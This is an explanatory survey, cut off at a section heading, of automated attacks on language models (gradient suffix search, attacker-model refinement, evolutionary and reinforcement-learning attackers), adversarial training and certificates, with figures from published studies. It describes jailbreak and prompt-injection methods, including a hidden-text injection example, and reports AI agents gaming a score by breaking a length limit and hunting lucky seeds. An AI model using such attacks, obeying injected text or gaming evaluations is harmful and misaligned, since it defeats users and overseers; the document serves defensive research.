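# Automated attacks, adversarial training and certified robustness for language models

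## What attacks, adversarial training and certificates each show

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. A person who words a request cleverly, or a program that tries thousands of wordings, can often still get behaviour that the developer meant to rule out. Researchers study this problem in three ways. An automated attack is a program, often itself a language model, that searches for inputs on which the target model fails. Adversarial training trains the model to behave correctly on such inputs. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the model's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set.

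### Terms

A model reads text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. The word "unhelpful" might be split into "un", "help" and "ful". The model turns each token into a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and computes everything else from those vectors. One extra space between two pieces of text can produce a very different sequence of tokens, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*.

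A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a tutoring model to give hints but never full solutions. A pupil would jailbreak the model by presenting an exercise as a text to proofread and getting the full solution back.

A prompt injection is an instruction that the model obeys against the wishes of those it serves. It is indirect when a third party hides it in a web page, email or file that the model reads. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a bread recipe on a page where a line of white text tells AI systems to praise one brand of flour. The injection works if the summary praises that flour. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's intent, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's.

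Any claim that a model resists attack needs a threat model, which states what attackers may change and know, what resources they may use, and what counts as success. For the tutor, it might state that the pupil may add up to 20 tokens to the end of an exercise, sees only the replies, may try 1,000 times, and wins if a reply contains the finished solution. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attack refutes the claim only if it stays within the stated limits. A pupil who wins by adding 200 tokens has learned something useful about the tutor, but hasn't disproved a claim that covers only 20.

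Researchers have standard terms for what an attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and its gradients, the numbers that measure how the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. Anyone who downloads the tutor has this access. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs, like the pupil who uses the tutor through a website. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box attackers into those who see the probability of each possible token and those who see only the finished text. Defenders in security traditionally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They may keep a secret only if they can replace it easily and nobody can extract it by querying the system, as with random numbers drawn afresh for each query.

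### Two bounds on one number

For an input $x$, let $S(x)$ be the set of inputs that the threat model allows an attacker to substitute for $x$. The model is robust on $x$ if it behaves correctly on every input in $S(x)$. Its robustness on a test set is the share of inputs in that set on which it is robust.

The word "every" makes this hard to measure. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing the failure, but an adversary who looks for it may find it. For text, the whole set is too large to check. If the vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens and the attacker may append 20 of them, $S(x)$ has about $10^{94}$ members. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that finding the exact worst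 case is NP-hard for most practical models, which means roughly that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

So researchers bound the number from two sides, using attacks and certificates. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on $x$, since one bad member of $S(x)$ is enough, but a failed attack leaves the question open because another program, or the same one with more time, may succeed. A certificate proves that no attack within $S(x)$ can work. If the method yields no certificate, the model may be weak on $x$, or the proof technique may be too crude to establish its robustness.

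An invented example shows how the two fit together. Researchers test a model on 100 prompts. Their attack breaks 60 of them, and a certificate covers 15 of the others. Then at most 40 prompts can be robust and at least 15 are:

$$\frac{15}{100} \;\le\; \text{true robustness} \;\le\; 1-\frac{60}{100}$$

True robustness lies between 15% and 40%, because 25 prompts were neither broken by the attack nor certified. Researchers who had run only the attack would probably have reported that the model "withstands" 40% of prompts, a figure that depends on the attack as much as on the model. Without any change to the model, a stronger attack might break 20 of those 25 prompts and lower the upper bound to 20%, and a tighter proof might raise the lower bound.

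Adversarial training, by contrast, changes the model and therefore the number that the bounds enclose, so neither old bound still applies. Suppose that after training, the 60 old attack texts break only 5 prompts. The new upper bound is then 95%, which is correct but nearly worthless, because the attack program fitted those texts to the old weights. The old texts are now a static attack set, a fixed list of known attack inputs that testers reuse without change. To learn whether training helped, the researchers have to run the search again on the new weights and recompute the certificate.

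The inequality also holds only if the attack and the certificate use the same model, the same $S(x)$ and the same test of correct behaviour. A certificate against three substituted tokens and an attack that appends 20 tokens do not bound the same quantity. If an attack breaks a prompt that a certificate covers, then the proof contains a mistake, the attack left the allowed set, or the two used different tests of correct behaviour.

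Some papers state the bounds the other way round. Schwinn and colleagues bound the worst damage an attacker can do, so attacks give the lower bound and certificates the upper. Chen and colleagues bound robustness, as this section does, and point to a second use of white-box results. A white-box attack overestimates robustness in the true worst case, since it may miss something. For a company whose users have only black-box access, the same figure is a cautious estimate, since attackers who know less should do no better.

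### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y$ is the correct behaviour on $x$, and $L$ is the loss, a number that is large when the model behaves badly. The formula describes a loop with two steps. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches $S(x)$ for the input with the highest loss, which is an attack on the current model. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the inputs found, averaged over the training data. The new weights have new weak points, so the loop starts again.

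If the true maximum loss is small for some $x$, no allowed attack on $x$ works, which is why Mądry and colleagues speak of a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, and the inner search only approximates it. A low loss at the end of training shows that this particular search, with this much computation, found no strong attack. Like a failed attack, it gives an upper bound on robustness but no lower bound.

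If every training pair consists of an attack and a refusal, a model can minimise the loss by refusing everything. To limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests and a common side effect of defences, the average in the formula has to include ordinary requests with ordinary answers.

### Why researchers pursue each line

People build attacks to learn how a system fails before someone malicious does. Carlini and colleagues add two reasons that have little to do with malicious attackers. If an adversary tries hard to break a system and fails, that is good evidence that random accidents won't break it either. The gap between human and machine performance on adversarial inputs is also a measure of progress, since a network that beats humans on ordinary test images can fall to chance accuracy when the images are changed in ways that wouldn't mislead a person.

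Researchers who work on adversarial training want a model that behaves well by itself, even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. They rely on attack research for both the inner search during training and an honest test afterwards. Researchers who work on certificates want a lasting result, since a proof still holds after someone invents a better search, provided that $S(x)$ was the right set.

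*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs to find only one way through a defence, while the defender must show that there is none.

### How the pattern arose with image classifiers

The three lines took their present shape in work on programs that label pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took up an earlier discovery, in which Szegedy had a part, that changes too small for the eye to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image. They traced the effect to addition. A network sums weighted values from a great many pixels, so an attacker who nudges every pixel slightly in the harmful direction gets a large total effect from tiny parts. One gradient computation gives the direction for all pixels at once:

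$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the nudge. On handwritten digits, a network of theirs mislabelled 89.4% of images altered in this way. They then trained a network on a mixture of clean and attacked images, renewing the attacks against the current weights as they went, and the error fell to 17.9%. As a control they trained on random noise of comparable size instead. The error stayed at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, so the benefit came from the search for harmful changes and hardly at all from the disturbance itself.

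However, one step along the gradient is a weak search. Mądry and colleagues found that when larger changes were allowed, a network could overfit to the one-step attack and have no resistance to an attack that took many small steps. They therefore used the many-step version, projected gradient descent, as the inner search. It repeatedly steps uphill on the loss and moves back into $S(x)$ if the step has left it. To test this search, they restarted it up to 100,000 times from random points around an image, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as a sign that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

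Their figures show why accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robustness. On digits, the same trained network labelled 93.2% of images correctly when the attack ran once for 40 steps, and 89.3% when it ran 20 times for 100 steps each. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the trained network labelled 87.3% correctly without an attack and 45.8% under the strongest attack tested.

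Many other defences of those years claimed good results against white-box attackers. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from a single conference, ICLR 2018, and found that seven appeared strong because of what they called obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless, so attacks that follow gradients failed to find harmful inputs that still existed. Athalye and colleagues got around this with fairly simple changes to the attacks. They used smooth approximations to compute gradients through steps that had no usable gradient, and averaged over many draws when a defence used randomness. The changed attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the threat models that the defenders had chosen. The method of Mądry and colleagues held up, as attacks succeeded on some images but no more than its inventors had acknowledged.

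An adaptive attack is one redesigned to defeat the particular defence under test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents adaptive attacks on thirteen further image defences. Each attack was designed by first asking why that defence might still fail.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wanted to leave this "cat-and-mouse game". Exact proofs existed, but only for networks of moderate size. Randomized smoothing works on larger networks by taking a vote among a model's answers on many randomly altered copies of the input. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the change to the original input that provably cannot overturn it. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, their best classifier for small changes was certifiably correct on 49% of images against any change of total size below 0.5, about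 enough to shift one pixel by half its range. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 67%. For changes up to 3.0, the best certified accuracy was 12%. Because the method estimates the vote by sampling, a certificate can be wrong with a small probability that the user sets in advance. The method may also fail to certify an image that no attack could flip, so 12% is a lower bound and doesn't show how many of the other images an attacker could flip.

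### What changes with text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. A gradient computed on embeddings may point to where no token exists, so the attack has to jump to a real token, which may be too far away for the gradient to remain accurate. Search therefore takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues cite a widely used attack that optimises a 20-token suffix in 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about 256,000 queries. Gradients can also make an attack less successful. Chen and colleagues removed them from their own attack, and restoring them lowered mean success on 50 prompts against a small Llama model with an input filter from 88.0% to 42.7%. The three runs with gradients had success rates of 42%, 82% and 4%, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Mądry and colleagues saw much more consistent convergence with images.

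The second difficulty is the choice of $S(x)$. For images, researchers settled on small changes in pixel values as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Text has no agreed counterpart. Adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a good paraphrase may replace every word and keep the meaning. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that a jailbreak has a natural neighbourhood at all. An image attack is interesting only if the picture still shows the same thing. Harmful instructions from a language model are unwelcome whatever the input was, so in principle $S(x)$ contains every possible text.

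A certificate for a small $S(x)$ can still be useful. A model that is robust on a large set is robust on every subset of it, so a model that fails when the attacker may add 20 tokens also fails when the attacker may write anything. Robustness on the small set is therefore necessary for robustness on the larger one, but not sufficient. A certificate for a few changed tokens gives no protection against a rewritten request. Rando and colleagues favour well-defined subproblems like these for scientific work, though they concede that researchers have not solved even the small-change problem for images after a decade.

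It is also less clear when an attack on text has succeeded. An image label is right or wrong, but whether a reply is harmful is a judgment, now usually made by another language model. Rando and colleagues report that many such judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. This makes the upper bound too low. If 10 of the 60 broken prompts in the invented example had produced only harmless replies, the upper bound would be 50%, not 40%.

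Expert humans can still beat programs at attacking language models, although a simple program is far better than any human at finding the pixel changes that fool an image classifier. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences in their 2025 study. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and human attackers in 100%. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because it sets the pooled efforts of a competition with more than 500 participants against one program. Even so, an upper bound on robustness that rests on automated search alone is probably too high. The problem is worse for adversarial training, because the inner search must run repeatedly while the weights change, and no developer can have 500 people attack the model at every step.

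## Experiments with automated attacks

Researchers attacked text classifiers, such as spam filters, before they attacked chatbots. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2017, uses gradients to pick the character or word whose replacement does most to change a classifier's answer. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues found universal triggers, short and often nonsensical token sequences that cause the same failure on many inputs, and used them to make language models produce offensive text. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes such attacks, which alter an existing input, from red teaming, which involves writing new inputs to find a system's failures, though the two share techniques.

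Programs of both kinds run much the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps: propose candidate inputs, score the target's responses, select the best candidates, and update whatever proposes the next batch. The four families below differ mainly in how they propose candidates and how much access to the target they need.

### Token search guided by gradients

An attack on text has to search by replacing whole tokens, and a 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows a million single-token replacements. The gradient only estimates their effects, and a replacement that helps at one position may stop helping when a neighbouring token changes. Some early methods adapted the approach used for images, treating tokens as continuous quantities during the search and converting them back into real tokens at the end. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on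 Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested two of these methods on Vicuna-7B, an open model from that year. Neither method made the model output the exact harmful sentence it was targeting for any of the 100 sentences tested.

Their own method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix $s$ to append to a harmful request $q$. It minimises

$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid q, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

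where $t_1, \dots, t_H$ are the tokens of a target text and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each. The target text isn't the harmful answer, which could take many forms. It is a short opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. A model that has begun a reply this way usually goes on to supply the content.

At each step, GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising tokens for each position in the suffix. It then draws a random batch of single-token replacements from the shortlists, runs the model on each to compute its actual loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. GCG needs white-box access and, at its standard settings, about 256,000 queries per suffix.

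Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds. Zou and colleagues ran GCG on 100 harmful requests, with a new suffix for each, and it succeeded on 99% against Vicuna-7B and 56% against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an older method that chooses one position in advance and compares replacements only there, reached 95% and 45%. This small difference in design mattered far more on the harder task of making the model produce exact sentences, where GCG succeeded on 88% against Vicuna and AutoPrompt on 25%.

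In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) later ran the published GCG code for the same number of steps on a different set of 100 requests. They measured a success rate of 2% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with the 56% that Zou and colleagues had measured. Both figures also depend on the requests and the grader, which differed between the two studies.

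GCG suffixes can also work against models whose weights the attacker cannot access. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix against four open models at once and tested it on commercial models with 388 new requests. It succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29.1% to GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% without a suffix. When they tried several suffixes in turn and counted a request as successful if any of them worked, the rates rose to 86.6% and 46.9%, but the rate for Claude 2 was only 2.1%. Longer optimisation eventually made transfer worse because the suffix overfitted to the open models.

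All of these models are now obsolete, but the method has more than 30 later variants, which *Claudini* (2026) compares using the same amount of computation for each. The best variant got 19 of 40 harmful queries past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend searching in ordinary text. Gradient search remains useful mainly to testers who have the weights of the model or a similar one.

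### Refinement by an attacker language model

Chao and colleagues used a second language model, instead of the gradient, to find jailbreak prompts. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a grader scores whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, comments on what to improve, and writes another prompt. PAIR needs only black-box access, and its prompts read as normal sentences, so a filter that looks for gibberish won't catch them.

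In the main experiment, PAIR ran 30 conversations of at most three rounds for each of 100 harmful requests, or at most 90 queries per request. It succeeded on 88% of the requests against Vicuna-13B, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2. A successful attack on Vicuna took 10 queries on average and cost less than three cents.

The averages cover only successful runs, so they leave out most of the queries made against a resistant model. The reported average against Llama-2 was 56 queries per success. If each of the 96 failed runs used its full allowance of 90 queries, the experiment used about 8,900 queries to get four successes, or more than 2,200 per success.

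*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes several variants of each prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work before querying the target. TAP sends the rest to the target and revises the prompts with the highest-scoring replies in the next round. On one set of harmful requests, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 on 90% with an average of 28.8 queries each, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 37.7. Mehrotra and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the replies and also checked them by hand.

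They then removed each part of the method in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning mainly affected the number of queries, which nearly doubled, while the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's.

PAIR and TAP look much weaker in recent tests of prompt injection. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested both against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to ignore injected instructions. Averaged over 13 datasets, PAIR succeeded in 16% of cases and TAP in 11%. Against a small model with no defence, each succeeded in 68% of cases, hardly more than the 63% achieved by inserting the instruction undisguised. Both methods used a small attacker model with 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably do better. Practitioners still use TAP. In a case study of its own product, the security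 company Dreadnode reports about 85% success against Meta's Llama Scout with TAP and other techniques (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*).

### Evolutionary search with model-written mutations

An evolutionary attack keeps a population of candidate texts, scores them, discards the weak ones and alters the survivors to produce the next generation. It needs no gradients, only replies it can score. Lapid and colleagues used an early version to find universal jailbreaks, which made it in effect a black-box counterpart of GCG. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) points out that the resulting prompts contained unreadable text, which defenders could probably block easily.

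Nasr and colleagues used a language model to write the mutations. A random change to a sentence usually ruins it, whereas a model can rephrase it, change its tone or combine it with another idea and keep it readable, so more of the candidates in each generation are worth testing. Unlike PAIR, the method pursues many lines of attack at once, so one bad idea doesn't use up the whole search.

Nasr and colleagues tested their evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with tools while hostile instructions sit in the data it reads. They attacked two defences meant to keep the model on the user's task, one that marks the trusted text and one that repeats the user's request at the end. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search, adapted to the defences, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. They assume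 an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence can fail, not how much computing power it takes to break it.

PIArena, a 2026 platform for testing prompt injection, includes a related search attack that starts from model-written rewrites in several styles and refines them with feedback from the defence. Yin and colleagues found that it succeeded in 21% of cases against Meta-SecAlign-8B, more than PAIR or TAP, using about 114 queries per case. On the undefended model it succeeded in 99%. Model-written variation seems to be enough against weak targets, but the attack often runs out of queries against a model trained to resist prompt injection.

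### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The methods so far start afresh on each case. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker model's own weights, so that success on one case helps with the next. With $\pi_\phi$ for the attacker model with weights $\phi$, $M$ for the target and $r$ for the reward, the objective is

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\big[\, r(x, M(x)) \,\big]$$

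The attacker model writes a batch of inputs $x$, the target answers them, a grader turns each answer into a reward, and a training step makes the attacker model more likely to write the kinds of input that were rewarded. The attack needs only black-box access to the target but full control over the attacker model.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used this loop on a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, with a classifier of offensive language as the grader. They first had an untrained attacker model write half a million questions, 3.7% of which drew offensive replies. After reinforcement learning, the rate passed 40%. But 78% of the trained model's questions contained the same word, because the model kept repeating one approach that worked. The 40% is a share of attempts, so it doesn't mean that the chatbot had ten times as many distinct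 weaknesses. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this problem mode collapse. Perez and colleagues could limit it by penalizing the attacker for drifting away from the original model, but this lowered the success rate.

Strong defences make the problem worse, as a common training method called GRPO shows. It samples a group of inputs for the same case and gives input $i$ the weight

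$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Take a group of ten with one success. The average is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the success gets a weight of $+3$ and each failure $-\tfrac{1}{3}$. The nine failures together pull as hard as the success, although a failure reveals little about what would have worked. If all ten fail, which is the usual case against a good defence, every weight is zero and the attacker model learns nothing.

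Yin and colleagues built PISmith to address both difficulties. It adds a bonus for varied output, which is largest while successes are rare, and gives rare successes extra weight. They trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker model on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, then tested it against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 1,700 cases from 13 datasets. The attacker succeeded in 87% of single attempts, and in nearly every case within ten attempts. Plain GRPO succeeded in 5% of attempts. Adding only the variety bonus raised this to 57%, and adding only the extra weight raised it to 9%, so the attacker had to find successes before it could learn from them. RL-Hammer, an earlier method that trains against an undefended model alongside the defended one, reached 48%.

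PISmith used 15,000 queries to the target in training and another 17,000 in the test. On the same cases, PAIR used about 74,000 queries and TAP about 82,000. For a single case, PAIR needs far fewer queries because it requires no training. At the reported averages, PISmith uses fewer queries in total after roughly 400 to 450 cases.

Reinforcement learning is now probably the strongest of the four families for prompt injection, at least for an attacker who can send thousands of queries. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests one decision by an agent, PISmith succeeded in 95% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model with defences against injection. TAP succeeded in 8% and PAIR in 1%. OpenAI's attacker model, GPT-Red, also uses reinforcement learning.

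### AI agents that design attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, AI agents wrote the search program itself. The researchers gave the agents, mainly one running Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published white-box attacks with their results. The agents had to design a better algorithm, test it within a fixed computing budget and try again, about 100 times per run. The researchers then tested the resulting programs on queries the agents hadn't seen.

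The best agent-written program got 32 of 40 harmful queries past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, compared with 19 for the best published attack. A second, independent run produced a program that got 30 past. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the task was to make the model output one fixed, harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. The best agent-written programs succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best published attack succeeded on 82% after automated tuning of its settings. The agents had developed these programs on other, smaller models, with random token sequences as targets, so the programs weren't merely exploiting a quirk of SecAlign.

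Most of the gain came from recombining published ideas and adjusting their settings, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. Agents without the library did much worse. The agents also gamed the score. Late in one run, the agent lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted limit, searched for random seeds that happened to score well, and started new searches from earlier solutions. Its training score improved a great deal without any improvement on unseen queries.

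Known attacks could evidently be made much stronger, which a defender would have missed by testing only with the attacks' default settings. *Claudini* concludes that any new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated tuning. All of these attacks need white-box access, so the results do not directly measure the danger to a model that attackers can reach only through a website.

### How automatic graders distort success rates

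Every method above needs a way to decide whether an attack worked. A search produces tens of thousands of replies, too many for a person to read, so the grading has to be automated. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic graders with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and their replies, about half of them jailbreaks. The experts agreed with one another 95% of the time.

If a share $p$ of attacks truly succeeds, and a grader has a false alarm rate $f$ and a miss rate $m$, the measured success rate is

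$$\hat p = p\,(1-m) + (1-p)\,f$$

The first three columns of figures in the table come from Chao and colleagues. The last two show the formula's results for a weak attack with a true success rate of 5% and a strong one with a true success rate of 90%.

| Grader | Agreement with experts | False alarms | Misses | Measured, if truly 5% | Measured, if truly 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% | 20% | 85% |
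| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% | 14% | 64% |
| Rule-based check used with GCG | 80% | 23% | 16% | 26% | 78% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% | 9% | 48% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% | 9% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% | 5% | 24% |

Most of these graders overestimate the success of weak attacks, and all of them underestimate the success of strong ones. Two studies that use different graders can therefore reach very different results on identical replies. Each error rate is a rough estimate from about 50 replies, and the graders date from 2023 and early 2024. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard for their experiments because they thought it worse to count harmless replies as jailbreaks than to miss real ones.

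The formula assumes one reply per case, but a search keeps trying until the grader labels a reply a success. If every failed reply had an independent 7% chance of a false alarm, ten tries would produce at least one false alarm in about half of cases. In practice the errors aren't independent. PAIR had up to 90 tries at each of 100 requests to Claude 2, and Llama Guard never labelled a reply a success, so it evidently handles plain refusals well. Its false alarms must occur mostly on borderline replies. A search that learns from the grader's verdicts may produce more of those replies, so a grader's error rate on ordinary text can understate its error rate under attack.

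Some experiments avoid the problem by choosing goals that a simple program can check, such as Zou and colleagues' exact-sentence task. AgentDojo checks whether the agent's actions changed its environment as the attacker wanted, for instance by sending the exact sum to the right account. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, which is practical when only the successes need checking.

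### What a success proves and a failure leaves open

A verified success doesn't show how often the failure will recur, because models usually sample their replies at random. On one set of questions about long documents, PISmith succeeded within ten attempts in 99% of cases, but only 61% of single attempts succeeded. The first figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the second to an attacker who can send only one email.

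Perez and colleagues treat a search that finds nothing as evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". This is useful to a developer worried about ordinary users, if the test questions resemble what those users ask, but it gives little assurance against someone who looks for unusual inputs.

Tests of GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo show that a low attack success rate can reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. Six fixed attack templates succeeded at most 2% of the time. PISmith, an attacker trained on part of the benchmark, succeeded in 24% of attempts, and in 38% of cases it succeeded at least once within ten attempts. After Yin and colleagues added more varied training examples, without changing the target, these figures rose to 52% and 75%.

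Adversarial training has to run its inner search repeatedly, so the compute used to train an attacker model can be spread over many cases. But the attacker is fitted to the target it trained against, so it needs more training as the target improves.

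## Experiments with adversarial training on open models

GCG, the gradient-guided token search, runs the model about 256,000 times to find one suffix. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that this takes 20 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Adversarial training needs fresh attacks every time the weights change. A short run of 500 updates with eight attacks each would need 4,000 suffixes, which would take more than 1,300 processor-hours to find. Jain and colleagues (2023) avoided generating fresh attacks by training on a static set, but the results were poor.

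Later methods need less computation for the search. Some reuse earlier attacks, and others search among the model's internal vectors, where gradients work much as they do on images. All of them need the model's weights, and researchers have tested them mostly on open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

### Reusing attacks

*HarmBench* is chiefly a benchmark of 510 harmful requests, with a standard grader that decides whether a reply carries out the request. It also introduces a training method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which keeps a pool of 180 attack texts. For each weight update, R2D2 draws eight texts at random, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, trains the model on the results and returns them to the pool. One update changes the weights only a little, so an attack on the previous version is a good starting point for an attack on the next. Every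 50 updates, the method resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Training for 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, about a tenth of what starting each search from scratch would have needed. But the inner search is weaker, because a text that stays in the pool throughout gets about 111 GCG steps on average, spread over many versions of the model, while a standard attack makes 500 steps against one version.

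Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, an open model with no safety training. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of test cases, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model against GCG. The closest comparison without R2D2 is Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers made from the same base with similar code. Every attack tested succeeded less often against the R2D2 model than against Zephyr, but the improvement was smaller for PAIR and TAP, in which a language model writes readable prompts, than for attacks that resemble GCG. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

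### Continuous adversarial training, step by step

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which moves the inner search from tokens to embeddings. The attack can change each embedding by any small amount, even if the result doesn't match a real token, so it can follow the gradient directly.

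Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $\hat y$ and a safe reply $y$, which is always the same one-sentence refusal. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of the request's tokens. The inner step adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token $i$ and repeats the following update ten times:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta)\big), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

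Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Each step makes the harmful reply more likely, and the limit $\epsilon$ keeps every changed embedding close to the original. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model.

The outer step then holds $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower a loss with three terms:

$$\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

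The toward term rewards the refusal under attack, and the away term penalises the harmful reply. The utility term preserves helpfulness. It uses an ordinary request $x_u$ and an ordinary answer $y_u$ from a public collection of conversations, and rises if the model starts to refuse such requests.

Suppose under attack the model gives the refusal a probability of 1% and the harmful reply 50%. The toward term is then 4.6 and the away term −0.7. If training raises the refusal to 90% and cuts the harmful reply to 0.1%, the terms fall to 0.1 and −6.9. The toward term is now close to its minimum of zero, but the away term has no minimum and falls by another 2.3 each time the harmful reply becomes ten times less likely. Without a limit, training could keep lowering this term while making everything else worse. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off for both terms, beyond which the gradient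 shrinks to a thousandth of its size.

R2D2 has the same three parts, but its away term, $-\log(1-p_\theta(\hat y \mid x'))$ for an attacked prompt $x'$, cannot fall below zero. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this version with their own attacks and could not find settings that made a model both robust and somewhat useful.

Their second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training with $p_0$, the model before training:

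$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(y \mid E(x))} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y \mid E(x))}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The quantity $h$ measures how far the odds have shifted from the harmful reply towards the refusal, compared with the original model under no attack. The loss sets a target for that shift. With $\beta = 0.25$ the target is 2, so the odds should rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The loss penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short of it, which keeps the model fairly close to the original and discourages blanket refusal. A smaller $\beta$ sets a higher target, and in their tests it made the model more robust but less useful.

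### How much the continuous search saves

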